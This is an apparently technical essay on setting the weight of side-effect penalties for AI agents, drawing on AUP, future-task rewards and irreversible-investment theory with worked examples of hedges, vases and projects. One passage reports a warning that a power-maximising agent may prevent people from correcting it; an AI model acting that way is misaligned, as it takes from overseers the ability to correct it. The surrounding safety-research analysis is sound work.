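| Chance of news per step, p | Average wait | Learning-to-discount ratio, p/(1 − γ) | Weight on a permanent loss |
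|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.91 |

An act that permanently lowers average attainable value by 10 should therefore carry a penalty of about 0.9, 5.0 or 9.1, depending on how soon the agent is likely to learn the true objective. An immediate gain of 3 from a shortcut outweighs the penalty only in the 0.9 case, where the agent is a thousand steps away from learning the objective.

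If news arrives at rate m in continuous time and the discount rate is r, the weight is m/(m + r). The weight depends only on the ratio m/r, and it is one half when the two rates are equal.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli group the same terms differently. In their Theorem 2.9 the agent receives (1 − p)R̄(s) + pA(s) at each step and uses γ(1 − p) as its discount factor. Their Proposition 3.3 divides this by 1 − p and subtracts what the agent could have attained by doing nothing, which gives something that looks like an ordinary penalty:

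R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) × [A(state reached by doing nothing from the start) − A(s)].

The coefficient here is the odds that the agent learns the true objective in a given step. At p = 0.01 the odds are only 0.0101, but the penalty applies at every step until the agent learns the objective, and these penalties add up to the 0.50 in the table. AUP with a stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once for breaking a vase, because afterward the vase would stay broken even if the agent did nothing. Using these odds as λ in AUP would therefore make the penalty about 49 times too low (own calculation).

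As p approaches zero, the odds p/(1 − p) also shrink to zero, and so does the weight on a permanent loss. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation with a chapter on the game, mistakenly states that the odds grow without limit as p approaches zero, and infers that AUP becomes more conservative when designers expect to correct the agent later. The workshop paper, published some months later, omits the passage.

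An agent that planned optimally over its own uncertainty would already include this weight, because maximising expected reward under such uncertainty requires keeping options open (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021, *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*).

### A project that may turn out badly

A single investment can be solved directly, so it can serve as a check on the weight. An irreversible project yields 10 a year forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, it is worth 200 if good and −200 if bad, so starting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40.

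An agent that waits for the news will start the project only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 at the moment the news arrives, and 120m/(m + 0.05) today. Waiting and starting now are equally good at m = 0.025, when the news takes 40 years on average (own calculation). If the news takes 100 years on average, waiting is worth 20 and the agent should start. If it takes 10 years, waiting is worth 80 and the agent should wait. As with the factory, the answer stays the same as long as no news comes.

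The penalty gives the same answer. Starting the project lowers average attainable value from 120 to 40, a permanent loss of 80. Until the news comes, the project brings in an average of 2 a year, worth 2/(m + 0.05) today. At m = 0.1, this income is worth 13 and the penalty is 80 × 0.1/0.15, or 53, so the agent waits. At m = 0.01, the income is worth 33 and the penalty is 13, so the agent starts the project. The two are equal at m = 0.025 (own calculation).

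The income counts only until the news arrives, because the attainable value already includes everything after that. If the agent counted the full 40 and then subtracted the charge, it would start the project at any m below 0.05, twice the correct threshold (own calculation). The discount factor γ(1 − p) in Theorem 2.9 prevents the same double counting, though γ also has other roles in these penalties.

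The agent would accept a forty-year wait for news only because it is so unsure about the project. If it were 90% sure that the project is good, starting would be worth 160 and waiting 180m/(m + 0.05). The agent should then wait only if m is above 0.4, which means news arrives within two and a half years on average. The weight is still m/(m + r), but the loss of attainable value falls from 80 to 20 (own calculation). A designer can therefore use the arrival rate to decide how heavily to weigh a loss, but still needs the probabilities to calculate the loss.

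### What the derivation assumes

The weight formula's most important assumption is that the loss stays constant over time. Suppose a gardening robot flattens some grass, and the loss shrinks by 5% each step as the grass recovers. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.14, because most of the damage will be gone before anyone says whether it mattered (own calculation). If the loss instead grows over time, the weight should be higher than the table gives.

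The chance of news must also stay constant. If a review will take place 100 steps from now, the weight is 0.99^100, or 0.37, even though the wait equals the average wait at p = 0.01. Ten steps before the review, the weight is 0.90 (own calculation). A robot whose owner checks its work at six every evening should be more careful at five in the evening than at seven in the morning, because by five it loses little by waiting. The derivation also requires that designers know p and that the news reveals the true objective all at once. Gradual evidence calls for a rule about how sure the agent must be before it acts.

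A less obvious assumption concerns the task reward. The formula uses R̄, the average over all possible true reward functions, but AUP uses the reward that the designers wrote. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 per step with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, so R̄ should include 0.1 per step for it. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, breaking the vase loses an average of 4.9 before the news and 5.0 after it. The derived penalty covers only the 5.0, because the 4.9 belongs in the task reward, where the designers forgot to include it. At p = 0.001, the penalty covers only 0.9 of the total loss of 9.9 (own calculation). This is a serious weakness of the second view, because penalties are supposed to help with the things that designers forget. It also gives some support to reading λ as a belief about how far the reward is misspecified, since the omitted part of the loss doesn't disappear when the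 news is slow.

Units are a problem here too. The derivation needs no conversion factor as long as A averages over reward functions that might be true, on their real scale. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli admit that such a distribution is hard to specify. They think existing penalties produce behaviour that is reasonably insensitive to it, but they have not proved this. If the auxiliary goals are random, a loss of 10 in attainable random reward may correspond to a loss of 1 or 100 in true reward, and λ has to convert between the two. The designer could find that factor by trial and still use the formula to adjust λ for timing. For example, if some λ worked well at p = 0.01, the formula implies a λ about 1.8 times as high at p = 0.1 (own calculation).

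Finally, the assistant in the game cannot influence when the human corrects it, but a real agent might. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach it easily.

An agent could also learn the true objective sooner by asking. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues object that the usual penalties discourage any plan with a large impact. They want the agent to start such a plan, pause before an action that would destroy option value, and get more information about the reward. They therefore subtract λ × impact only when the agent picks its next action, and leave it out of the reward that the agent plans with. A kitchen robot might then heat the pan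 and fetch the eggs before it asks whether to crack them. If someone is there to answer, p is close to 1 at that moment and the weight is close to γ, its highest possible value. This high weight does little harm because the wait is short.

### Testing a penalty against a later correction

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used the game to grade AUP in two of the small grid worlds from the earlier AUP experiments, those with the crate and the pedestrian. They chose a true reward function that the agent never saw and assumed the human would reveal it at step 10. The agent's score was the true reward it had collected by then, plus γ^10 times the most it could collect afterwards.

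The table below compares an AUP agent with one that optimised only the task reward. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary goals, with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996. Each entry is the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

| True reward function | Crate world | Pedestrian world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random draws: share with AUP ahead | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random draws: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
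| 1,000 random draws: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The same function with all signs reversed | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages in the fourth row are unsurprising because AUP was built to pass these tests, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge. Their size presumably reflects how long the damage lasts. A loss of 2 at every step, forever, adds up to a discounted total of 500 at γ = 0.996 (own calculation).

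The last row is better evidence for the idea behind the game. In that row the true reward function favours the side effect, so the AUP agent spent its first ten steps avoiding something it should have done. It lost only 2 points in the crate world and 20 in the pedestrian world because it could still cause the side effect after the correction, whereas the agent that had wedged the crate in the corner could not get it out again.

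In the pedestrian world, AUP did no better than chance on random reward functions, although a few large gains raised its mean. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli are unsure why. Perhaps bumping into the pedestrian leaves the agent about as able to reach other states as before, and a random reward function gives no special importance to the pedestrian.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli report results for a single λ and a single correction date, and they did not calculate λ from that date. The tests therefore support the score as a measure of side effects, but they don't show that a derived coefficient works better than a tuned one. The researchers also state that they have not derived AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that the choice of baseline, and of whether to penalise gains as well as losses, "remains more of an art than a science".

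### Expecting another task in the same place

An earlier derivation starts from the possibility of a later task instead of a correction. As Victoria Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a broken vase matters because someone may later ask the robot to put flowers in it for a dinner party. It wouldn't matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into an extra reward for being able to do whatever comes next:

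extra reward in state s = β × D × average over goal states i of V_i(s).

Each possible future task is to reach a particular state i. V_i(s) measures how easily the agent can get there from s, as R does in relative reachability, with γ as the discount factor. D is the chance that the next task arrives now. It is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ at every step before that, because Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe this as approximately a special case of their Theorem 2.9, in which every candidate reward function rewards a single state.

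The arrival rate appears in the formula, but designers can't set it separately from γ. In the experiments, agents that computed V_i exactly had γ = 0.99, so a new task comes after 100 steps on average. Agents that estimated V_i with a neural network had γ = 0.95, which shortens the average to 20 steps. The delayed specification game avoids this constraint by treating p and γ as separate parameters.

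Rewarding the agent for its future options brings back the sushi problem, because a later task may involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and give credit for a future task only if the reference agent could also complete it. Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the agent gets no credit for saving it. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

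The penalty in Proposition 3.3 lacks this protection, even though it also compares against doing nothing. The term for doing nothing is the same whatever the agent does, so it never affects which policy is best. An agent following the formula would still take the sushi unless its candidate reward functions included the customer's interest in eating it (own inference from the proof).

Krakovna's 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, but she later switched to running the comparison from the start. Her new example is a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the door counts as already open once the robot has opened it, so the robot has no incentive to close it. It does have an incentive if the comparison is with a world where the door stayed shut. On AXRP, Krakovna added that the from-the-start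 baseline is also flawed, because a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been at work.

In the tests, the exact version with the reference agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other worlds, where the agent had to get past a vase, a box, or two boxes. A fifth world, with three boxes, needed more memory than the exact version had. The neural-network version was less reliable:

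| Average per episode | No extra reward | Future-task reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with the sushi | 0 | 0.05 |
| Side effects, vase | 1 | 0.12 |
| Side effects, one box | 1 | 0.22 |
| Side effects, two boxes | 2 | 0.53 |
| Side effects, three boxes | 3 | 1.04 |

The coefficient β stands for the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. Suppose an act lowers the average V_i by L from now on. The agent loses β(1 − γ)L at every step of the current task and βL when the task ends. With discounting, these losses add up to βL, however long the task takes (own calculation). In the model, another task is certain to come and γ already accounts for the wait, so β should be 1 if the next task is worth as much as the current one.

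Instead of setting β to 1, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the highest at which the agent could still complete its current task. The exact agents had to earn full reward, and the others at least 90% of it. This method makes the agent as careful as it can be without failing at its task, whether or not the future tasks justify that much care. It also removes the influence of timing that the derivation was meant to introduce. If a lower chance of new tasks cut the whole extra reward in half, the same search would choose a β about twice as high, and the agent would behave as before. When asked on AXRP how to choose the weight for a new task, Krakovna suggested starting high and lowering it, which she called "an ad hoc way to do it".

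## When evidence arrives gradually

Most evidence about what people want arrives gradually. Suppose a gardening robot could dig out an old hedge. Its owner may never say outright whether the hedge should go, but may complain about the shade one week and admire the nesting birds the next. Each remark makes one answer a little more likely, but none settles the question. Besides waiting for evidence, the robot therefore has to decide how sure it must be before it digs, which it would not have to do if all the news came at once.

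In the simplest model, removing the hedge is either good, and gains 1 a year forever, or bad, and loses 1 a year forever. The robot can wait as long as it likes and keeps hearing remarks while it waits. If b is the probability it gives to removal being good and r is the discount rate, removing the hedge now is worth (2b − 1)/r. At a discount rate of 5%, this is 0 when b = 0.5, 4 when b = 0.6 and 16 when b = 0.9.

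### How the belief moves

Suppose the robot gets a yearly report that is right 60% of the time. Starting from 50%, a favourable report raises its belief to 60% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40%. Starting from 90%, the same reports move it to 93% or 86%, and from 99% they move it by less than one percentage point (own calculation). The robot can't predict which direction its belief will move, because if it expected the next report to raise its belief, it should have raised it already.

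In continuous time, the reports become a steady reading that averages +1 a year if removal is good and −1 if it is bad, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ a year. Let s be the gap between the two averages divided by the noise, here 2/σ. Over a short time dt, the belief changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation

s × b(1 − b) × √dt.

The factor b(1 − b) is largest at b = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as b approaches 0 or 1, as in the example with the yearly reports. For gradual evidence, the information arrival rate is s². A yearly report that is right 60% of the time carries about as much information as a steady reading with s² = 0.16 (own calculation).

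*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2025) uses the same equation for an investor who watches noisy signals about a project that is either good or bad.

### Choosing when to stop waiting

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision maker watches a quantity that changes randomly and chooses when to act. Here that quantity is the robot's belief, and the best rule is to act as soon as it reaches a threshold. The threshold stays the same over time because evidence arrives at a constant rate and the robot's remaining horizon doesn't change.

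With a higher threshold, the robot makes fewer mistakes but acts later, or never. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe this as a choice between a smaller net benefit sooner and a larger one later. The table below shows the trade-off for a robot that starts at b = 0.5, with s² and r both equal to 0.05 (own calculation). The third column gives the value today of one unit of reward paid when the belief first reaches the threshold, allowing for both the delay and the chance that it never does.

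| Threshold | Value of acting there | Value today of one unit paid there | Value today of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 10.0 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 16.0 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The best threshold is two thirds. A robot that insisted on being 90% sure would lose more than half the value of the opportunity.

To find the threshold in general, let F(b) be the value of waiting. Waiting pays nothing in the meantime, so F has to grow at an average rate of r to make up for discounting. The belief has no tendency to rise or fall, so this growth can only come from the shape of F. F curves upward, which means that a small rise in belief adds more value than an equal fall takes away. Setting the average gain from these movements equal to the cost of discounting gives

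½ s² b²(1 − b)² F″(b) = rF(b).

The opportunity is worthless if the act is certainly bad, so F(0) = 0. The solutions that satisfy this condition are

F(b) = A × (1 − b) × (b/(1 − b))^a, where a = (1 + k)/2 and k = √(1 + 8r/s²).

Two conditions determine the remaining unknowns, the constant A and the threshold b*. First, waiting and acting must have the same value at the threshold, so F(b*) = (2b* − 1)/r. If waiting were worth more there, the robot should not act yet, and if it were worth less, the robot should have acted sooner.

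Second, the two values must have the same slope at the threshold, so F′(b*) = 2/r. If the value of acting rose more steeply, the two values would meet at a kink. A robot at the kink could wait a moment longer, then act if its belief had risen and keep waiting if it had fallen. The average gain would be proportional to the size of the belief's movement, and so to √dt, while the loss from the delay would be proportional to dt. For a short enough delay the gain is larger, so the robot shouldn't act at the kink. If the value of waiting rose more steeply, it would be below the value of acting just before the threshold, and the robot should have acted earlier.

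Dividing the second condition by the first removes A:

(a − b*) / (b*(1 − b*)) = 2/(2b* − 1).

Multiplying out gives

b* = a/(2a − 1) = ½ + 1/(2k).

Tolonen-Weckström derives a formula for any gain and loss, and it reduces to this one when the two are equal.

### The charge that gives the same threshold

A designer could get the same behaviour from a robot that compares only the value of digging now with zero, by charging it a fixed amount for digging. The robot would then dig when (2b − 1)/r exceeds the charge. For this to happen exactly at b*, the charge has to be

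(2b* − 1)/r = 1/(kr).

The table gives the threshold and the charge for three learning-to-discount ratios (own calculation). The last column shows the accuracy a yearly report would need to carry about as much information as the gradual evidence, at r = 5%.

| s²/r | k | Belief threshold | Charge at r = 5% | Accuracy of an equivalent yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 52% |
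| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 56% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 66% |

In this model, 0.67 is the right threshold even for an irreversible act, although one in three of the acts taken at that point will be bad. This is because the evidence arrives slowly and each year of waiting loses a year's gain if the act is good. As the ratio grows, the threshold approaches certainty and the charge approaches 20, the full value of an act known to be good.

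The threshold depends on s² and r only through their ratio. If both double, everything happens twice as fast and the threshold stays the same. The penalty halves, because a permanent gain of 1 a year is worth half as much at twice the discount rate. If the penalty is measured as a share of 1/r, the value of a certainly good act, the coefficient is 1/k, which depends only on the learning-to-discount ratio. It is 0.11, 0.33 and 0.71 in the three rows.

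Unequal stakes also change the threshold. Without learning, the robot should act when the odds, b/(1 − b), exceed the loss divided by the gain. The prospect of more evidence multiplies this threshold by a/(a − 1), which is 1.25, 2 and 5.8 in the three rows. If a bad removal loses three times what a good one gains, then at s²/r = 1 the robot needs odds of 6 to 1, or a belief of 0.86 (own calculation, from Tolonen-Weckström's formula).

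The penalty works only if the agent's estimate of the act's value changes as evidence arrives. Suppose designers write a fixed reward that makes removing the hedge worth 8. The robot will dig it up on the first day if the penalty is 6.7, and will never dig it up if the penalty is 14.1, however often the owner complains about the shade. Many reinforcement learning agents have fixed rewards like this, so a penalty can't make them wait for evidence unless someone updates the reward as the evidence comes in.

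The agent must also expect the same penalty whenever it acts. Postponing the act then reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion, so an agent that plans ahead has no reason to delay an act whose gain exceeds its penalty. If it expected no penalty for acting next year, it could put the act off year after year, as in the factory example (own inference).

### When the value never settles

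The best-known rule for irreversible investment, which Dixit and Pindyck's book made standard, applies to a different kind of uncertainty. The firm knows the project's current value V, but V keeps changing by a random percentage, with an annual standard deviation of σ, the volatility. The firm can pay a fixed cost C at any time to get the project. While it waits, it forgoes the project's income, which is a constant share of V each year.

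The firm should invest when V reaches β/(β − 1) times C. If the payout rate equals the discount rate r,

β = (1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²))/2.

With both rates at 4%, β is 2 at a volatility of 20%, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At a volatility of 40%, β is 1.37 and the trigger rises to about 3.7 times the cost (own calculation). McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, had already found that it can be optimal to wait until benefits are twice the cost for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values".

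Dixit and colleagues compare the trigger to a monopolist's price. A higher price earns more on each sale but loses customers. Similarly, a higher trigger earns more when the firm invests, but the firm reaches it later, so the payoff is discounted more. In both cases the best markup depends on how quickly the loss grows as the price or trigger rises.

The formula for β is the formula for a with σ² in place of s². A volatility of 20% at r = 4% makes σ²/r equal to 1 and doubles the required ratio of value to cost, just as s²/r = 1 doubles the required odds in the hedge model. But volatility means different things in the two models, so a designer can't assume that a volatility from the investment literature will work as the information arrival rate.

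In the investment rule, volatility (σ) sets both the amount of uncertainty and the rate at which news arrives. A higher σ widens the range of values the project might have in ten years and makes the value change faster. The formula therefore can't show what happens if the firm learns more quickly but remains just as uncertain. In the hedge model, b describes how uncertain the robot is and s² describes how fast it learns, so a designer can change one without the other.

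Noise can have opposite effects in the two models. Doubling the volatility of V from 20% to 40% raises the investment trigger from 2 to 3.7. Doubling the noise in the robot's readings, from σ = 4 to σ = 8, cuts s² to a quarter of its value and, at a discount rate of 10%, lowers the belief threshold from 0.74 to 0.63 (own calculation). If an agent's estimates fluctuate, a designer should therefore find out whether the true value is changing or the measurements are poor before raising the penalty.

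Some models contain both kinds of uncertainty. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Investment timing under incomplete information*, study a project whose value the firm can observe but whose growth rate it doesn't know. The firm should invest when the combination of value and belief about growth crosses a boundary, so the right decision depends on the value's past path as well as its present level. They also find that the option to invest does not always become more valuable as volatility rises, presumably because volatility also hides the growth rate. A later erratum addresses a mistake in one of the proofs, but the hedge formula does not depend on it. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) obtains a similar rule for a project with fluctuating profits and unknown growth, in which the firm should invest when current profit exceeds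 a threshold that depends on its belief.

### Why the value of waiting fades

The standard investment rule assumes that a project's future value always remains uncertain. A project that has tripled in value can still rise or fall by 20% next year. But a belief approaches certainty as evidence accumulates, so waiting for more evidence becomes less valuable.

The table below shows this for the hedge at s²/r = 1 and r = 5%, where F(b) = 5b²/(1 − b). The last column shows the value if the robot learned the truth today (own calculation).

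| Belief that removal is good | Dig now | Wait for a belief of 0.67 | Learn the truth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −16 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.30 | −8 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.90 | 16 | already past it | 18 |

At a belief of 0.5, waiting is worth 2.5 more than the robot's best option without further evidence. This advantage falls to 0.5 at a belief of 0.6 and to zero at two thirds. It also shrinks at lower beliefs, reaching 0.06 at a belief of 0.1, where the robot would leave the hedge alone anyway.

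There are three reasons for this. First, evidence is useful only if it might change the decision, and a robot that is 90% sure will rarely change its mind. Even learning the truth at once would add only 2 to the 16 it expects from digging now, whereas it would add 10 at a belief of 0.5. Second, the belief moves more slowly near certainty, because the same information changes beliefs more when they are uncertain to begin with (Graham-Tomasi, 1993). Third, the robot gives up more by waiting as its belief rises. It loses an expected gain of 2b − 1 each year, which is 0.8 at a belief of 0.9.

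*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that quasi-option value equals the lower of the values of two financial options, one that pays off if the project turns out well and one that pays off if it turns out badly. Plotted against the project's value, quasi-option value has the same shape, a tent with its peak where the outcome is most in doubt.

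The fixed charge of 6.7 equals the value of waiting at the threshold, but at a belief of 0.6 waiting is worth only 4.5. The robot still makes the right choice, because below the threshold digging is worth less than both the charge and the value of waiting. But a designer should not treat the charge as the value of keeping the hedge at every belief. If digging also brought another gain, such as a bonus for finishing the garden today, the excess charge at a belief of 0.6 could make the robot refuse to dig when the bonus made digging worthwhile (own inference).

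Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, examine when delay is optimal for an agent that must move to collect its reward. The agent starts on a line with a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. It gets noisy readings of the uncertain reward at set times and is penalized for both time and effort. They compared an agent that could expect a second reading with one that had only the first, with the same starting point and first reading. The prospect of a second reading made delay optimal mainly when the difference in value between the two rewards was small relative to the noise and the penalty for waiting was low. This was true both for an agent that chose its speed freely and for one that followed a nonlinear model of opinion formation.

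They also work out how many readings can be worth waiting for. After j readings, one more can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)),

and it does so only if the two rewards currently look equal. In their example σ is 0.5, so the maximum is 0.141 after the first reading, 0.027 after the seventh and 0.024 after the eighth (own calculation from their formula). Waiting for another reading costs 0.05, and moving to either reward costs at most 0.0253. To be on the safe side, they assume that an agent that waits will then collect its reward without any cost of moving, while an agent that commits now pays the full 0.0253. Even then, another reading has to be worth more than 0.05 − 0.0253 = 0.0247, so the agent can ignore every reading after the eighth. The method gives no limit if waiting for a reading costs less than the bound on the cost of moving.

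The benefit of evidence fades for a different reason here than in the hedge model. A robot that is back at 50% after ten years of mixed remarks can gain as much from the next remark as it could on the first day. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent averages its readings, so each new one counts for less, even if the two rewards still look equal. In one of their examples, a second reading leaves the estimate at 1.10 but makes the agent more confident in it, which changes the best action.

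A constant threshold therefore suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether the owner wants the hedge gone. If the question is how much the owner values the hedge, the agent should require a smaller margin as readings accumulate, and a designer who bases a penalty on the first few readings should lower that penalty later (own inference).

### Evidence that has a price

So far, the robot could only wait for evidence, but it could also ask the owner. At a belief of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5%, an immediate and complete answer would be worth 9.2 more than waiting when s²/r is 0.1, 7.5 more when it is 1, and 4.2 more when it is 8 (own calculation). Asking is therefore worth most when evidence arrives most slowly by itself, which is also when the charge is lowest. A designer who plans to set a low charge because little evidence will arrive by itself should first check whether the agent could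 ask.

In *Valuing Options to Learn*, Murto (2004) works out when a firm should pay for information about a project. The project is worth θx − I. The firm can observe x, which fluctuates like a market price, but doesn't know θ, the project's quality. At any time, it can pay a fee to learn θ or invest without knowing it. In Murto's example, an oil company watches the oil price and can pay for a test well to find out how much oil there is.

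The information is worth almost nothing when x is very low, because even a good project isn't worth starting yet, or when x is very high, because even a poor project is worth starting. If the information's peak value between these extremes is less than the fee, the firm should never buy it. Otherwise, waiting to buy it postpones the fee but raises the chance that the project turns out to be so good that the firm should have started it earlier.

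In the illustration, θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the investment costs 1 and the fee is 0.1. With a discount rate of 5%, a volatility of 15% and no growth in x, the firm should buy the information when x reaches 1.25. The information is worth most when x is higher, at about 1.46. A firm that couldn't buy the information should wait until x reaches 1.6 and then invest without knowing θ. After buying the information at 1.25, the firm has a 36% chance of learning that it should invest immediately (own calculation from Murto's formulas).

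Higher volatility in x makes the option to learn θ less valuable, although it makes the option to invest more valuable. According to Murto, when x is very volatile, investing at a somewhat wrong time matters less, so information that would improve the timing matters less too. This is another reason not to treat volatility as a measure of how much an agent stands to learn.

An agent may also learn by doing part of the act. The robot could remove one metre of hedge and see how the owner reacts. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) models an investor who learns faster as the investment grows. Under certain conditions on how much faster the investor learns, the best plan is to invest a little more each time the investor's confidence in the investment reaches a new high.

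In Tolonen-Weckström's main model, the investor buys a project in ten equal parts, and each purchase reveals more of the project's hidden past record. When the purchases together reveal ten years of records, the thresholds for the first three are below 50%, so the investor should buy the first part even if the project is somewhat more likely to be bad than good. The information is worth more than the expected loss. The charge 1/(kr) would prevent this purchase because it can only raise the threshold above 50%.

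An agent can sometimes get better evidence without committing to an option. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues made the readings more accurate near the uncertain reward, so that the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.4 at the far end of the line to 0.1 at the near end. In one case, the first reading suggested that the uncertain reward was slightly worse than the known one. An agent whose readings were equally accurate everywhere started towards the known reward. The agent whose readings improved with proximity went towards the uncertain reward despite the first reading, and the second reading showed that this reward was slightly better. The first agent's estimate changed in the same direction, but by then the agent had gone too far for turning back to be worthwhile. A penalty on any change from doing nothing would discourage the second agent's detour, whereas a penalty on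 lost options would allow it for as long as the agent could still turn back with little loss (own inference).

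## What a constant coefficient costs

If a company gives all its household robots the same λ, the penalty for an irreversible act could be wrong for three reasons. Some owners correct their robots every day and others hardly ever, so the right penalty differs between homes. Within one home, the right penalty may change as the robot becomes surer of what its owner wants. Even on a single afternoon, the right penalty may differ between choices, because the robot may soon learn a lot about one and never learn anything about another.

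### The same coefficient in different homes

We can quantify the first error with the gradual-learning model. Suppose the robot deciding whether to dig out a hedge has a discount rate r of 5%. When the learning-to-discount ratio s²/r is 1, the right penalty for digging is 6.7, and the robot digs once it is two thirds sure that the owner wants the hedge gone. If the company sets the penalty at 6.7 in every home, this threshold stays at two thirds however fast the evidence arrives, because the robot digs whenever the value of digging, (2b − 1)/r, exceeds the penalty.

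A robot that starts at even odds and digs when its belief reaches B can expect

value = (2B − 1)/r × D(B), where D(B) = 0.5 / [(1 − B) × (B/(1 − B))^a].

D(B) is the value today of one unit of reward paid when the belief first reaches B. It equals the value of waiting at 0.5 divided by the value of waiting at B. The ratio uses a = (1 + k)/2 and k = √(1 + 8r/s²), as before.

At s²/r = 8, a is 1.21 and the best threshold is 0.85. Digging at that threshold is worth 14.1 and D is 0.41, so the opportunity is worth 5.75 today. With the fixed charge, the robot digs when digging is worth 6.7 and D is 0.65, so the opportunity is worth 4.33. Because the charge is too weak, the company loses 25% of the attainable value.

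At s²/r = 0.1, a is 5 and the best threshold is 0.56. Digging at that threshold is worth 2.2 and D is 0.37, for a product of 0.82. With the fixed charge, digging is worth 6.7 but D is only 0.047, for a product of 0.31. The fixed charge is therefore too strong, and the loss is 62%. The table adds two intermediate cases (own calculation).

| s²/r | Best threshold | Value with the best threshold | Value with the fixed charge | Loss |
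|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 5.75 | 4.33 | 25% |

The two large losses differ because each mistake brings the robot a different benefit. When it digs too early at s²/r = 8, it gains less than half as much from digging, but it digs sooner and is more likely to dig at all, which makes up for part of the loss. When it holds out for two thirds at s²/r = 0.1, it triples its gain from digging, but evidence arrives so slowly that D falls to about an eighth of what it was.

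The order of the two losses reverses in absolute terms, where the loss is 1.42 under the weak charge and 0.51 under the strong one. The order also depends on the starting belief. A robot that is 70% sure from the start will dig at once under the fixed charge. At s²/r = 0.1 this is the right decision, so the fixed charge causes no loss. At s²/r = 8 the robot gets 8.0 by digging at once but could have had 9.6 by waiting, a loss of 17% (own calculation). Other models of how evidence arrives would give other figures.

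Experiments with other kinds of penalty also suggest that one coefficient rarely suits every setting. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports that no single coefficient for penalizing constraint violations worked well on all five simulated control tasks.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) compared fixed and varying coefficients in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plans with a learned model of its world and adds to an action's estimated cost where the model is unreliable. In small worlds, the added cost is κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. In 100 random grid worlds, they compared fixed κ values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with a κ that was raised after each round of training if the measured cost was over the limit and lowered if it was under.

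The agent with the adjusted κ did not exceed the limit in any of the 100 worlds. With κ fixed at 0, the agent approached the best possible policy as training went on but broke the limit more often than any other version. With the other fixed values, the agents met the limit on average from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating and their final policies earned less reward. Ma and colleagues infer that the same κ was too low for some worlds and too high for others.

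This result is evidence against a constant coefficient, but it gives little support to the view that designers should derive the coefficient. The adjusted κ followed observed costs, and the penalty was for errors in the agent's model rather than for lost options. Ma and colleagues had also derived a penalty from theory, but found it so conservative that the agent's planning problem might have no solution.

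### The same coefficient while the agent learns

The second error can occur with the irreversible project described earlier, which yields 10 a year if it is good and loses 10 a year if it is bad. The agent is 60% sure that the project is good, the discount rate is 5%, and conclusive news takes ten years on average. The right penalty for starting is 53, and the agent should wait.

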